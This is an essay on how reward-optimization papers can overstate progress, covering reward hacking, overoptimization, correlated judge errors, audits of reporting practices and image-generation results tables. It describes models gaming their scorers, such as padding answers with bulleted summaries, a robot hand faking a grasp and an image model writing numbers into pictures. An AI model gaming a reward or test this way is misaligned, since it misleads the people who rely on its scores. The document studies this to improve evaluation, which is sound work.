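# Reporting practices that let reward-optimization papers overstate progress

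## How a reward-optimized model is trained, scored and reported

Post-training is further training of an already trained generative model to improve its outputs by some measure. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of documents, which makes it good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, supplies the name and then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of office and stops. Image generators are also post-trained, usually to produce pictures that people like better or that follow the request more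 closely.

Some post-training teaches the model to imitate good examples. Much of the rest uses reward. The model produces several outputs, a scorer gives each one a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A paper that proposes a new algorithm has to show that it beats the older ones, and the reward is the easiest evidence to report because the training code already computes it. But it is weak evidence, since a method can raise the reward by producing better outputs or by producing outputs that the scorer overrates, and comparing rewards alone doesn't show which happened.

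### Where the reward comes from

Three kinds of reward are common. One is the score from a learned preference model. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one, and researchers train a reward model to predict those choices and give any output a single score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible, uses this score as its reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the score's weakness to compressing many human considerations into one number. Surface features that reliably won approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, remain in the score and become easy ways to raise it.

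An automatic check, or verifiable reward, compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs a program against a set of tests. The check is exact, but it covers only the final answer or the test results. A lucky guess with an invented derivation therefore gets the same reward as a sound proof.

For questions with no answer key, such as requests for medical advice, researchers often use a model judge to score each response against the prompt's rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. A response that meets criteria worth 5 and 2 points out of a total of 10 gets 0.7.

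Both the judge and the rubric can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. Gaps in the rubric are harder to spot. If no criterion penalizes false statements, even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will reward a long answer full of them.

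### Proxy, target and reward hacking

The target is what the reward is meant to stand for, such as correct answers or images that people prefer. The optimized reward is the score that training pushes up, also called the proxy when it stands in for something else. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the average proxy score minus the average true quality, with both on the same scale. The size of the gap proves little by itself. A scorer that adds half a point to everything has a gap of 0.5 but still ranks every output correctly, so optimizing against it does no harm. Optimization does harm when the scorer overrates some outputs more than others and training can lead the model to produce them.

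Reward hacking means raising the optimized reward in ways that do not serve the target. Wang and colleagues require true quality to degrade, while Wahi also counts cases where it stays the same. In Wahi's example from a production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The wider definition is the useful one for comparing methods, since that prompt would win a comparison it should tie. Neither definition requires intent, because an algorithm that keeps whatever scores well can arrive at a flaw in the scorer without representing it.

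In overoptimization, true quality first rises with the proxy, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Overfitting differs from reward hacking. An overfitted model has memorized its training prompts, so it scores high on those and lower on new ones. Lambert points out that both scores concern the same task and only the data differ. In reward hacking, the improvement carries over to new prompts, but the model has improved at something other than the intended task. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. This raises its score wherever a rubric includes "well-organized", whether or not the model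 has seen the prompt before.

### Terms in a results table

A results table shows a new method's score beside that of a baseline, the model or method used for comparison. The baseline may be the starting model with no further training or an older training algorithm.

The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as data order and output sampling. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that reinforcement learning results are often highly sensitive to initialization and hard to reproduce, so a small lead from a single seed may be luck.

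Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 10%, and the same model has a pass@10 of about 65%.

Best-of-N draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. This optimizes for a high score without changing the model, and a larger N means stronger optimization.

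Drift is how far the trained model has moved from the model it started from. It is usually measured by KL divergence. Researchers sample outputs from the trained model, take the log-probability that each of the two models assigns to them, and average the difference. Two identical models have zero drift. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues compute drift as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 for N = 100. They also found that reinforcement learning drifts far more than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimization, so equal drift does not make two different kinds of method comparable.

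### Four levels of test

Evidence that post-training worked can come from four levels of test, which differ in how much the test shares with the training.

Reward on the training prompts is the lowest level of evidence. If it rises, the optimizer is working, which rules out a broken training run, but the gain could still come from memorization or reward hacking.

The next level applies the same reward to held-out prompts, meaning prompts kept out of training. A model that had only memorized answers would lose its advantage here, provided that the test problems had not leaked into the training data. But the scorer is still the one used in training, so "held-out" in a table does not mean "independent". Wahi points out that testing new inputs with the same biased judge can reveal memorized cases but miss a shortcut that works on that judge for any input. The bulleted summary passes this test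 easily, and so did the models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a weak judge. Their scores from that judge kept rising on held-out prompts while their scores from a panel of stronger judges levelled off.

A related metric is one not used in training that shares data, architecture or blind spots with the optimized reward. It can catch the quirks of a single scorer. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used in training stopped carrying over to the other. Agreement between the two models would have been less informative than this disagreement, because any mistake present in both halves of the data would have raised both scores.

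Using a different company's model as the judge helps only to a limited extent, because the judge can still share errors with the model it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer, which inflates the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, with stronger dependence among the most accurate ones, including judges from different providers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average of 0.39 for another panel.

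By a standard formula, n judges with average error correlation r carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9/4.12, or about 2.2, independent ones. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so at that correlation even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

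The highest level is an independent measure, one whose errors the optimized reward does not share. For example, if the reward was an automatic image score, blinded human judgement is an independent measure. Such a measure can still be noisy or have too small a sample to settle a close comparison, but the noise does not bias the comparison toward the method that best gamed the reward.

Whether human judgement is an independent check on a model depends on where the model's reward came from. Casper and colleagues examine the usual way of assessing a reward model, which is to train a language model against it and ask people whether they approve of the outputs. Because the reward model was also trained on human approval, failures in training and evaluation will correlate. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object using ratings from people who watched it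 on a flat screen. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. New raters with the same view would have approved too, even if they had been carefully blinded. A sensor that registered whether the hand held the object would have been an independent check. A human study of an RLHF model can reveal errors that the reward model made in imitating people's judgements, but it tends to miss errors in the judgements themselves.

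A public benchmark can be a related metric or an independent measure, depending on what it shares with the reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) treats benchmark scores and training rewards as two forms of the same problem, because both are proxies that can diverge from their targets under selection or optimization.

### A worked example of shared error

A small calculation shows how much shared error can matter. Suppose each output has a true quality Q and the scorer makes an error E on it. Q and E are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is P = Q + E. Someone draws 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest P.

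Variances of independent quantities add, so P has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 standard deviations as the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws. The distribution is symmetric, so the highest draw is on average half that distance above the mean, or about 2.51 standard deviations. The average proxy score of the chosen output is therefore 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

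Quality and error count equally in the sum and have the same spread, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. Selection therefore raises true quality by about 1.77 and error by the same amount. With a perfect scorer, true quality would have risen by 2.51.

A second scorer then grades the chosen output. Its score is Q + F, where F is standard normal and independent of quality but has a correlation of 0.5 with E. When E is 1.77, F averages half of that, about 0.89, so the second scorer shows a gain of 1.77 + 0.89, or about 2.66. This overstates the true gain by half, even though nobody optimized against the second scorer. A scorer with independent errors would show 1.77 on average. Repeating the selection on a held-out prompt with the original scorer gives 3.55 again.

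A correlation of 0.5 is fairly high but plausible. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Those correlations are for right-or-wrong verdicts rather than continuous scores, so the comparison is rough.

Drift offers a partial check. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that when quality is normally distributed, a method with drift K can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations. For best-of-100 that limit is about 2.7, so under this assumption quality can't have risen by the full 3.55. In practice, though, the spread of true quality is rarely known.

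If every method inflated its score by the same factor, a paper's rankings would hold. They stop holding when the scorer's errors vary more for one method than for another. Suppose the procedure above is method A, and method B draws candidates whose quality varies just as much but whose scoring errors have twice the spread, perhaps because it varies length and formatting more freely. Suppose also that the second scorer's errors spread out in the same way. The standard deviation of method B's proxy score is then √5, and quality accounts for only a fifth of the winning score.

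| Average gain of the chosen output | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized reward | 3.55 | 5.61 |
| Related metric (error correlation 0.5) | 2.66 | 3.36 |
| Independent measure | 1.77 | 1.12 |

Method B wins on the optimized reward and on the related metric, and it is the worse method.

True quality still rises in both columns because, when errors are independent and normally distributed, a higher proxy score always implies higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues derive this result, but in their own experiments true quality peaked and then fell. Their main explanation is that a reward model learns from ordinary outputs, and optimization produces outputs unlike those. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model keeps favouring length well past the point where it helps.

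Wahi constructs a case small enough to compute exactly, using a model with five possible outputs. One output appears 16% of the time and has a true quality of 0.90 and a proxy score of 0.80. Another appears only 0.5% of the time and has a true quality of 0.10 but a perfect proxy score of 1.00. As best-of-N draws more outputs, the proxy score keeps rising, while average true quality rises and then falls. True quality is 0.31 without selection and 0.68 at around eight draws, when the good output is usually selected. It drops to about 0.10 by a thousand draws, because the rare bad output almost always appears and is selected.

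When two judges score a model throughout training, one score rising while the other falls is more informative than a gap between their final scores. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant, which cannot make the two curves move in opposite directions. They add that this inference fails if the stronger judge's own errors change as the model changes, so they also examined which criteria the training judge had wrongly credited.

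## Counts of what papers report

No published study appears to have counted how many post-training papers compare methods only on the reward they optimized. A coded sample of image-generation papers covers only part of the field. Researchers have audited reporting habits in neighbouring fields and in parts of reinforcement learning for language models, and these audits give an idea of how limited a published evaluation can be. They don't show how common the practice is in post-training papers, because none of the auditors recorded whether the metric in a results table was also the training reward.

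### Reliance on a single metric

The largest of these audits covers machine translation. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) annotated the 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020 that had "MT" or "translation" in the title and compared at least two systems. For each paper, they recorded the automatic metrics, whether people had judged overall translation quality, and whether differences had been tested for statistical significance. They also recorded whether the paper copied scores from earlier papers, whether it used a standard scoring tool, and whether systems with copied scores had used exactly the same data.

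Nearly every paper (98.8%) reported BLEU, which scores a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human reference. In 74.3% of papers, and 82.1% of those from 2019 and 2020, BLEU was the only metric and there was no human evaluation. Better metrics were available. Researchers had proposed at least 108 new ones over the decade, but 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper at the same conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them. Marie and colleagues suggest that authors kept using BLEU so that they could compare their results with earlier work, and found reviewers who objected when it was missing. The same pressure could lead post-training papers to keep reporting a flawed reward once a few well-known papers have reported it.

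Significance testing also declined, peaking at 65% of papers in 2011 and falling sharply after 2016. Few papers copied scores from earlier papers before 2015, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. Copied BLEU scores are often not comparable, because the score depends on how the text is prepared. Marie and colleagues got scores from 25.5 to 27.8 for the same translations from one system by varying only the preparation.

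A significance test would not have fixed the reliance on BLEU, because it accounts for chance in the choice of test sentences but not for errors in the metric. On a 2020 Japanese-to-English task, NiuTrans scored 26.6 BLEU and Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored 25.5, a statistically significant difference. On chrF, a metric based on character sequences, Tohoku-AIP-NTT was marginally ahead, but the difference was not significant. Human evaluators also ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first.

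The coding rules bias the counts in both directions. A paper got a "yes" if even one of its comparisons met the criterion, which makes the field's reporting look better than it is. But a paper that didn't mention a significance test got a "no", even if its authors had run one.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, and that the two research communities rarely learn from each other. If so, the decade of reliance on BLEU is a relevant precedent for work on reward models. But a metric's errors matter more once someone trains a system against it, and Marie and colleagues did not record which systems had been tuned for BLEU. Their 74.3% figure is good evidence that a field can accept a single metric for years despite its known weaknesses. We can infer little from it about how much the comparisons overstated progress,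 and the percentage may not apply to post-training, where papers often report several benchmarks.

Reporting more metrics helps only if the authors have a reason for choosing them. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 634 uses of automatic metrics and found no stated reason for about 77% of them. Another 10% followed previous work. Authors justified only five uses by the metric's agreement with human judgement. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) found that organizers of shared tasks, in which several teams compete on the same problem, often chose a metric without a convincing argument, although the choice can change the ranking. Readers of a reward-optimization paper need to know whether the metric shares errors with the reward, and authors who give no reason for a metric are unlikely to tell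 them.

### Human judgement and examples of outputs

Schmidtová and colleagues also counted human evaluations in 110 papers from 2023: all 36 from the main track of the International Conference on Natural Language Generation, and 74 from the generation track of the Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Eight papers had no system to evaluate. Of the rest, 98 used automatic metrics (94%), 59 used human evaluation (57%) and 53 used both (51%). The paper gives 102 as the number remaining, but its percentages and counts (98 + 59 − 53) both imply 104. The discrepancy changes no percentage by more than two points.

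By subtraction, 45 papers, or 43%, used only automatic metrics. This isn't directly comparable with the 74.3% for machine translation, since many of the 45 may have used several metrics. The 43% figure still suggests that human evaluation was fairly common in text generation in 2023, so it is harder to excuse a post-training paper for omitting it on the ground that nobody does it.

The percentages look more certain than the coding behind them. Six authors independently coded the same four papers, and their agreement was 0.59 on which evaluation methods a paper used and 0.41 on which task it addressed, where 1 is perfect agreement. Identifying whether a paper has a human study is easier than naming every metric, so the 57% figure is probably more reliable than those scores imply, but four papers are too few to be sure.

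Even a correct count of human evaluations would overstate the number of independent checks. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) audited 284 papers from 2023 to 2025 that used human judges to evaluate medium- or long-form text. Of the 37 questions in the audit's codebook, 20 covered basic details needed to reproduce a study, and papers often omitted such details. The audit also found a rapid shift toward collecting human judgements to check a model judge.

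A reward-optimization paper can include a human evaluation even if no person has compared its methods. For example, people may be shown to agree with a judge on a few hundred ordinary outputs, and the judge is then used to compare two trained models. Those outputs may be the wrong ones to check, because a judge that is reliable on ordinary text can fail on text that training has pushed far from it, as an overoptimized reward model does. Every paper sampled in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* had a human evaluation, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many papers lack one.

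An easier check is to print some outputs. A reader who sees a few answers from each model can spot many forms of reward hacking, such as opening every response with a tidy bulleted summary. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers, half on language and half on vision. The language papers were 20 from each ACL meeting from 2017 to 2021. The vision papers were 25 from each of three years of a leading computer vision conference and 25 from a 2021 conference on medical imaging. The authors divided the papers among themselves by expertise and coded which metrics each paper reported, whether the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and what further analysis it included, such as error bars or examples.

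Hutchinson and colleagues note that evaluations typically include neither examples of model behaviour nor error analyses. They present this as a qualitative observation from reading the papers, so it should not be treated as a rate. They also found that papers typically gave single numbers without error bars, and fairly often called a result "significantly better" without a statistical test.

The remark probably applies less well to reward-optimization papers than it first seems to. Many of the sampled papers concern tasks such as classification or marking regions in medical scans, where a few examples add little to an accuracy score. Researchers who build generative models have more reason to show outputs. The sample also ends in 2021, before most of the current post-training literature was published.

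### Reinforcement learning papers

Two audits from 2026 address the subject much more directly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps of a long attempt deserve credit for the final reward. It covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 and audits the full text of 42. Fifteen of the 42 concern reasoning, where the model writes a single answer. The other 27 concern agents that act over many turns, a mixture of the two settings, or several agents working together.

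Zhang recorded what each paper offered as evidence that its result was not luck.

| Evidence of uncertainty | Papers (of 42) |
|---|---|
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| Repeated evaluation of one trained model | 7 |
| Resampling of test results only | 1 |
| Significance test only | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 |
| None reported | 21 |

A claim about a training method requires repeating the training, because repeating only the evaluation captures the chance in sampling answers but not in the rest of the run. Only 1 of the 15 reasoning papers repeated the training, compared with 9 of the other 27. Zhang warns that the difference may reflect the cost of training or the maturity of the tasks. It may also be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.07). The subset was not a random sample, so Zhang does not generalize its numbers even to the other papers in the survey.

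Repeated runs would not expose reward hacking. If a method reliably exploits its reward model, ten runs will produce a narrow error bar around an inflated score. Yet half of these papers omitted even repeated runs, the more familiar safeguard against luck, when reinforcement learning was already well known to be sensitive to random seeds.

Another of Zhang's counts relates more directly to reward hacking. Of the 42 papers, 40 included a baseline that assigns reward to the whole attempt, but only 19 of those fully matched the model, data and compute budget. The other 21 matched them only partially. An unmatched budget can give one method more optimization than the other, and so more opportunity to exploit a flawed reward.

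Zhang's inventory also gives a rough idea of the tests used, listing mathematics benchmarks as the primary ones for 13 of the 15 reasoning papers. These benchmarks mark the final answer right or wrong, as a verifiable reward in mathematics does. If a paper trained on that reward, its main comparison is therefore at the second of the four levels of test, which uses the same kind of reward on held-out prompts. Because a correct answer is most of what researchers want, the errors shared by training and test are narrower than with a learned preference model, though lucky guesses and contamination remain possible. A direct audit that combined these papers with those that train and test on a preference score would produce an alarming total with little meaning.

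*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) compares 80 methods, selected from 150 candidate records, for reducing the compute used in training. Much of that compute goes to generating rollouts, the attempts from which the model learns. A method can generate the same rollouts faster, or it can let the model learn as much from fewer of them. Sixty-seven of the 80 papers gave a number for only one of these gains (50 for speed and 17 for the reduction in rollouts), 12 gave numbers for both, and one gave a number for neither.

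Some systems keep generating rollouts while the model is being updated. This avoids idle time, but the model then learns from attempts by an older version of itself. It may need more rollouts to reach the same quality, which would cancel part of the speed gain. Papers on 15 of the 17 methods in this family reported a speed gain, but none of them quantified the effect on the number of rollouts needed. Gholipour and colleagues attribute this to authors evaluating the effect that their method was designed to have. That explanation would also apply to a paper that trains on a reward and then reports the reward.

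These counts are about efficiency, though, and a paper that reports one kind of efficiency gain may still have tested answer quality properly, so 67 of 80 is not an estimate of how many papers evaluate by reward alone.

### When the missing metric changes the winner

*Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (Thomas, 2026) audited 40 papers from 2022 to 2025 in a field outside language models. Bayesian optimization looks for the best option in a few expensive trials, for example when a laboratory must choose which compounds to test next. The audited papers covered versions that carry information over from earlier tasks. One family of metrics measures whether the search had found the best option by the end, and another measures how quickly it found good options along the way, so a paper that reports only one can conceal weak results on the other. Only 20% of the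 papers reported both. Half reported several variants from one family, and the remaining 30% reported a single metric.

Thomas then ran experiments in which the choice of metric changed which method won. On a drug-response benchmark with 100 trials per task, a method that explores uncertain options found the best one 68.7% of the time, against 65.2% for a greedy method that always picks the option that looks best so far. But the greedy method did better on the speed metric. Two papers could therefore run the same experiment, report one metric each, and name different winners, both with accurate numbers. Changing the budget could also reverse the result, since with 50 trials per task the greedy method was better at finding the best option too. Yet 39 of the 40 papers never varied the budget within their experiments.

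Both metrics use the true outcomes of the trials. They disagree because they measure different things that a user might want. This differs from reward hacking because neither metric is a flawed proxy for the other. The limited lesson that carries over is that leaving out a second measure can hide a reversal, which readers cannot detect from the first measure alone. How often that happens in post-training is a separate empirical question.

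### How to run a direct audit

The missing count would be fairly easy to produce. For each paper, coders would identify the main claim that one method beats another, and then the highest level of test that supports it. The main claim is a better unit than the individual metric because adding one independent measure to a table of reward scores can support the claim in a way that adding many related metrics can't.

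The audit needs a sampling frame, a full list of eligible papers to draw from. A paper would qualify if it trains a generative model against a reward and compares at least two methods. The auditors should set the venues and dates beforehand and search full texts as well as titles, since many relevant papers mention reward training only in the methods section. They should also publish the rejected papers with reasons, as Zhang plans to do for the 92 records screened for the credit-assignment survey. The sample has to be random, and separate draws of papers that use preference models, automatic checks and model judges would keep the mathematics papers from dominating the result.

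Most of the difficulty lies in the coding rules. Authors describe their tests in ways that do not map neatly onto the four levels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open language model, is a useful borderline case. Its developers trained against an open reward model and also tracked that reward model's score on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a separate benchmark, calling this an "external diagnostic". The prompts were external but the scorer was not, so coders should put this measurement at the second level, whatever other tests the developers ran. The codebook would need a ruling for each such case:

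| What the paper reports | How to code it |
|---|---|
| The training reward model's score on another benchmark's prompts | Same reward, held-out prompts |
| A different reward model trained on overlapping human preferences | Related metric |
| Accuracy on new mathematics problems after training on answer checks | Same reward, held-out prompts; record the reward as verifiable |
| Human ratings that only check the model judge | No human comparison of methods; code the judge by what it shares with the reward |
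| Blinded human choices between the two methods' outputs | Independent measure, unless the reward learned from the same kind of judgement |

For papers that report both the optimized reward and an independent measure, coders should also note whether the same method scores best on both. The share of papers where it doesn't would probably underestimate how often the wrong method gets the highest reward across the field, because authors who found a reversal have a reason to leave out the independent measure.

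Two people should code every paper independently. Thomas used a single human coder, who found relevant passages with a language model and then checked them against the papers. This is a sensible division of labour, and storing a quotation for every decision lets others verify it, but using one coder gives no measure of how much the result depends on that person's reading. Thomas also dropped a headline figure from an earlier, machine-generated tally after paper-by-paper coding failed to reproduce it, which is a reason to have people make the final decisions.

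Raw agreement between coders can mislead when most papers fall into one category. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In Zhang's survey, two researchers coded whether each method addressed the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps. They agreed on 36 of 42 papers, or 86%. But most papers got a "yes", so chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement, and kappa was only 0.54. A reward-only audit could have the same problem if the practice is very common or very rare.

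For a random sample of n papers in which a share p has the flaw, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest when p is one half. If half of 100 sampled papers have the flaw, the margin is 9.8 percentage points, giving a range of about 40% to 60%. That is precise enough to distinguish a rare lapse from a standard practice. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 385 papers. Comparisons between groups need larger samples. With 50 preference-model papers and 50 verifiable-reward papers, the margin on the difference is nearly 20 points.

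These margins cover only sampling error. If the true share is 30% and coders misclassify one paper in ten in each direction, they will report 34% on average, however many papers they read. Some errors would also arise when a paper does not state which scorer was used for training. Released code can sometimes settle that, and one audit has already examined 50 code repositories. The published count should put the remaining papers in a separate "not stated" category.

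## Reading the results tables of image-generation papers

Reward-only comparisons are easy to see in text-to-image papers because the same few automatic scorers serve both as training rewards and as columns in results tables. ImageReward is the training reward in one experiment below and an "out-of-domain" check in another. Whether a column counts as independent evidence depends on which reward each model was trained on, so readers have to check each row.

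### What the common scorers measure

Most of these scorers build on CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers so that an image's list is close to that of a caption that fits it.

| Scorer | What it measures | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match between image and prompt | Closeness of the image and the prompt in CLIP |
| PickScore | Which image people would choose | CLIP, trained further on users' choices between images |
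| HPSv2 | Which image people would choose | CLIP, trained further on another set of human choices |
| ImageReward | Which image people would choose | BLIP, a different image-and-text model, trained on human rankings |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | How attractive the image is, whatever the prompt | A linear formula on CLIP's numbers, fitted to 176,000 human ratings |
| GenEval | Whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position | An object detector, with CLIP identifying colours |
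| OCR reward | Whether the requested words appear in the image | A text-recognition program |

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are related metrics because all three are trained on people's choices between images. PickScore and HPSv2 are also both built on CLIP. All seven metrics score one image at a time.

A table in *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how the preference scores move together. It includes three public models trained with Flow-GRPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method. Each started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, and was trained on a single reward.

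| Model | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 0.85 | 5.36 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 0.274 | 1.06 | 5.32 |
| Flow-GRPO on OCR | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.280 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 0.316 | 1.29 | 5.90 |

Each Flow-GRPO model beats the other two on the reward it was trained on. The PickScore model also leads on HPSv2.1, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, but its GenEval score is lower than the starting model's. If the table had only the preference columns, the PickScore model would look better than the starting model in every respect. The table can't show whether people prefer its images or the four scorers all reward qualities that people don't value.

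The size of a reported gain also depends on which row of the table is used as the baseline. Zheng and colleagues report that their method, DiffusionNFT, raises the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98. The starting model scores 0.24 without guidance, a standard sampling setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely. People normally use the model with guidance, and it then scores 0.63. This doesn't change the final score, but a user would see a gain of 0.35 rather than 0.74.

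### Eight comparisons from six papers

Comparisons from five papers, coded by hand, show what image-generation papers report. The earliest paper, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), introduced a method called DDPO. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) propose ways to limit reward hacking or its side effects. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tests public models and proposes no training method.

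| Comparison | Reward trained on | Other measures | Diversity | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues: DDPO against an older algorithm | File size; aesthetic predictor | None | No | No |
| Black and colleagues: DDPO against DPOK | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor (related) | No | No |
| Zheng and colleagues: DiffusionNFT against Flow-GRPO | One reward at a time | None | No | No |
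| Zheng and colleagues: one model trained on five rewards | GenEval, OCR, PickScore, CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, UnifiedReward (related) | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues: D²-Align against earlier methods | HPSv2.1 | DivGenBench (measures variety) | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues: GDRO against Flow-GRPO and others | OCR or GenEval | UnifiedReward (a different kind of scorer) | No | Yes, for OCR |
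| Passaro and colleagues: DFR against RAM and others | OCR or GenEval | Drift; PickScore and ImageReward, reported but not used to judge hacking | Yes | No |
| Bhatnagar: Flow-GRPO against best-of-16 | GenEval | One judge related to the reward, one of another kind | Yes, as a side result | Yes |

The table is only an illustration and cannot support an estimate for the field, because it covers only main results, the papers were not chosen at random, and papers about reward hacking are heavily over-represented. Even so, the four comparisons that promote a stronger or faster optimizer include neither diversity nor human judgement, while every comparison from a paper about hacking or evaluation includes at least one of them. Chen and colleagues also note that Flow-GRPO's evaluation lacked a quantitative measure of diversity.

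### When reward is the right measure

The image generators in these papers are diffusion models or close relatives, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. DDPO treats each of 50 steps as a decision and raises the probability of decisions that led to high-reward images. The older algorithm in the comparison, reward-weighted regression, uses only the finished images and retrains the model on them, giving high-reward images more weight. Black and colleagues ran both on three rewards: small file size, large file size and the aesthetic predictor's score. They plotted reward against the number of images scored, and DDPO led on all three.

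There is a good case for this design because Black and colleagues asked how well an algorithm can maximize a given reward, and the reward is the right measure for that question. The file-size rewards are the clearest example. Their proxy and target are the same, so a human study would add nothing to the claim that DDPO produces smaller files than its rival.

The defence also covers flawed rewards, as long as the paper claims only better optimization. When DDPO was used to train a model to produce large image files, the model eventually produced pure noise. In another experiment, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the reward came from a vision-language model, which reads images and answers in text. The image model learned to write something like the number into the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. This is evidence that DDPO optimizes the reward well,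 but not that the pictures improved. Black and colleagues openly reported these failures and left overoptimization to future work. For their sample images, they hand-picked the last checkpoint before deterioration.

A higher reward alone doesn't show that an optimizer is better, because any optimizer can usually raise the reward by letting the model drift further from where it started. Many methods maximize the average reward minus β times the drift, measured as the KL divergence from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model produces an image with reward 1 in 10% of cases and an image with reward 0 otherwise. With β = 1, the ideal solution has an average reward of 0.23 and a drift of 0.07. With β = 0.5, the reward is 0.45 and the drift is 0.41. The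 second result looks almost twice as good, even though only β changed and the optimizer is the same.

A fair comparison holds either drift or reward equal and compares the other. The comparison between DDPO and DPOK did neither. DPOK, a method developed at the same time, penalizes drift, but Black and colleagues ran DDPO without a penalty. DDPO scored higher on both the training reward, ImageReward, and the aesthetic predictor, but some of that lead could come from the missing penalty. Black and colleagues also copied the DPOK scores from its paper, where each of the four prompts had its own model, whereas DDPO used one model for all four. The aesthetic predictor was still useful because its score for "four wolves in the park" dropped within 25,000 reward queries, which Black and colleagues interpreted as overoptimization.

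To compare methods at equal reward, Passaro and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several methods and evaluated each run at the first checkpoint that reached a set GenEval score. They measured drift by generating 64 images per prompt from the trained model and 64 from the starting model, then computing the distance between the two sets in the features of an image-recognition network. These distances are meaningful only relative to one another. They measured diversity with DreamSim, a measure of visual difference tuned to human judgements, averaged over pairs of images made for the same prompt.

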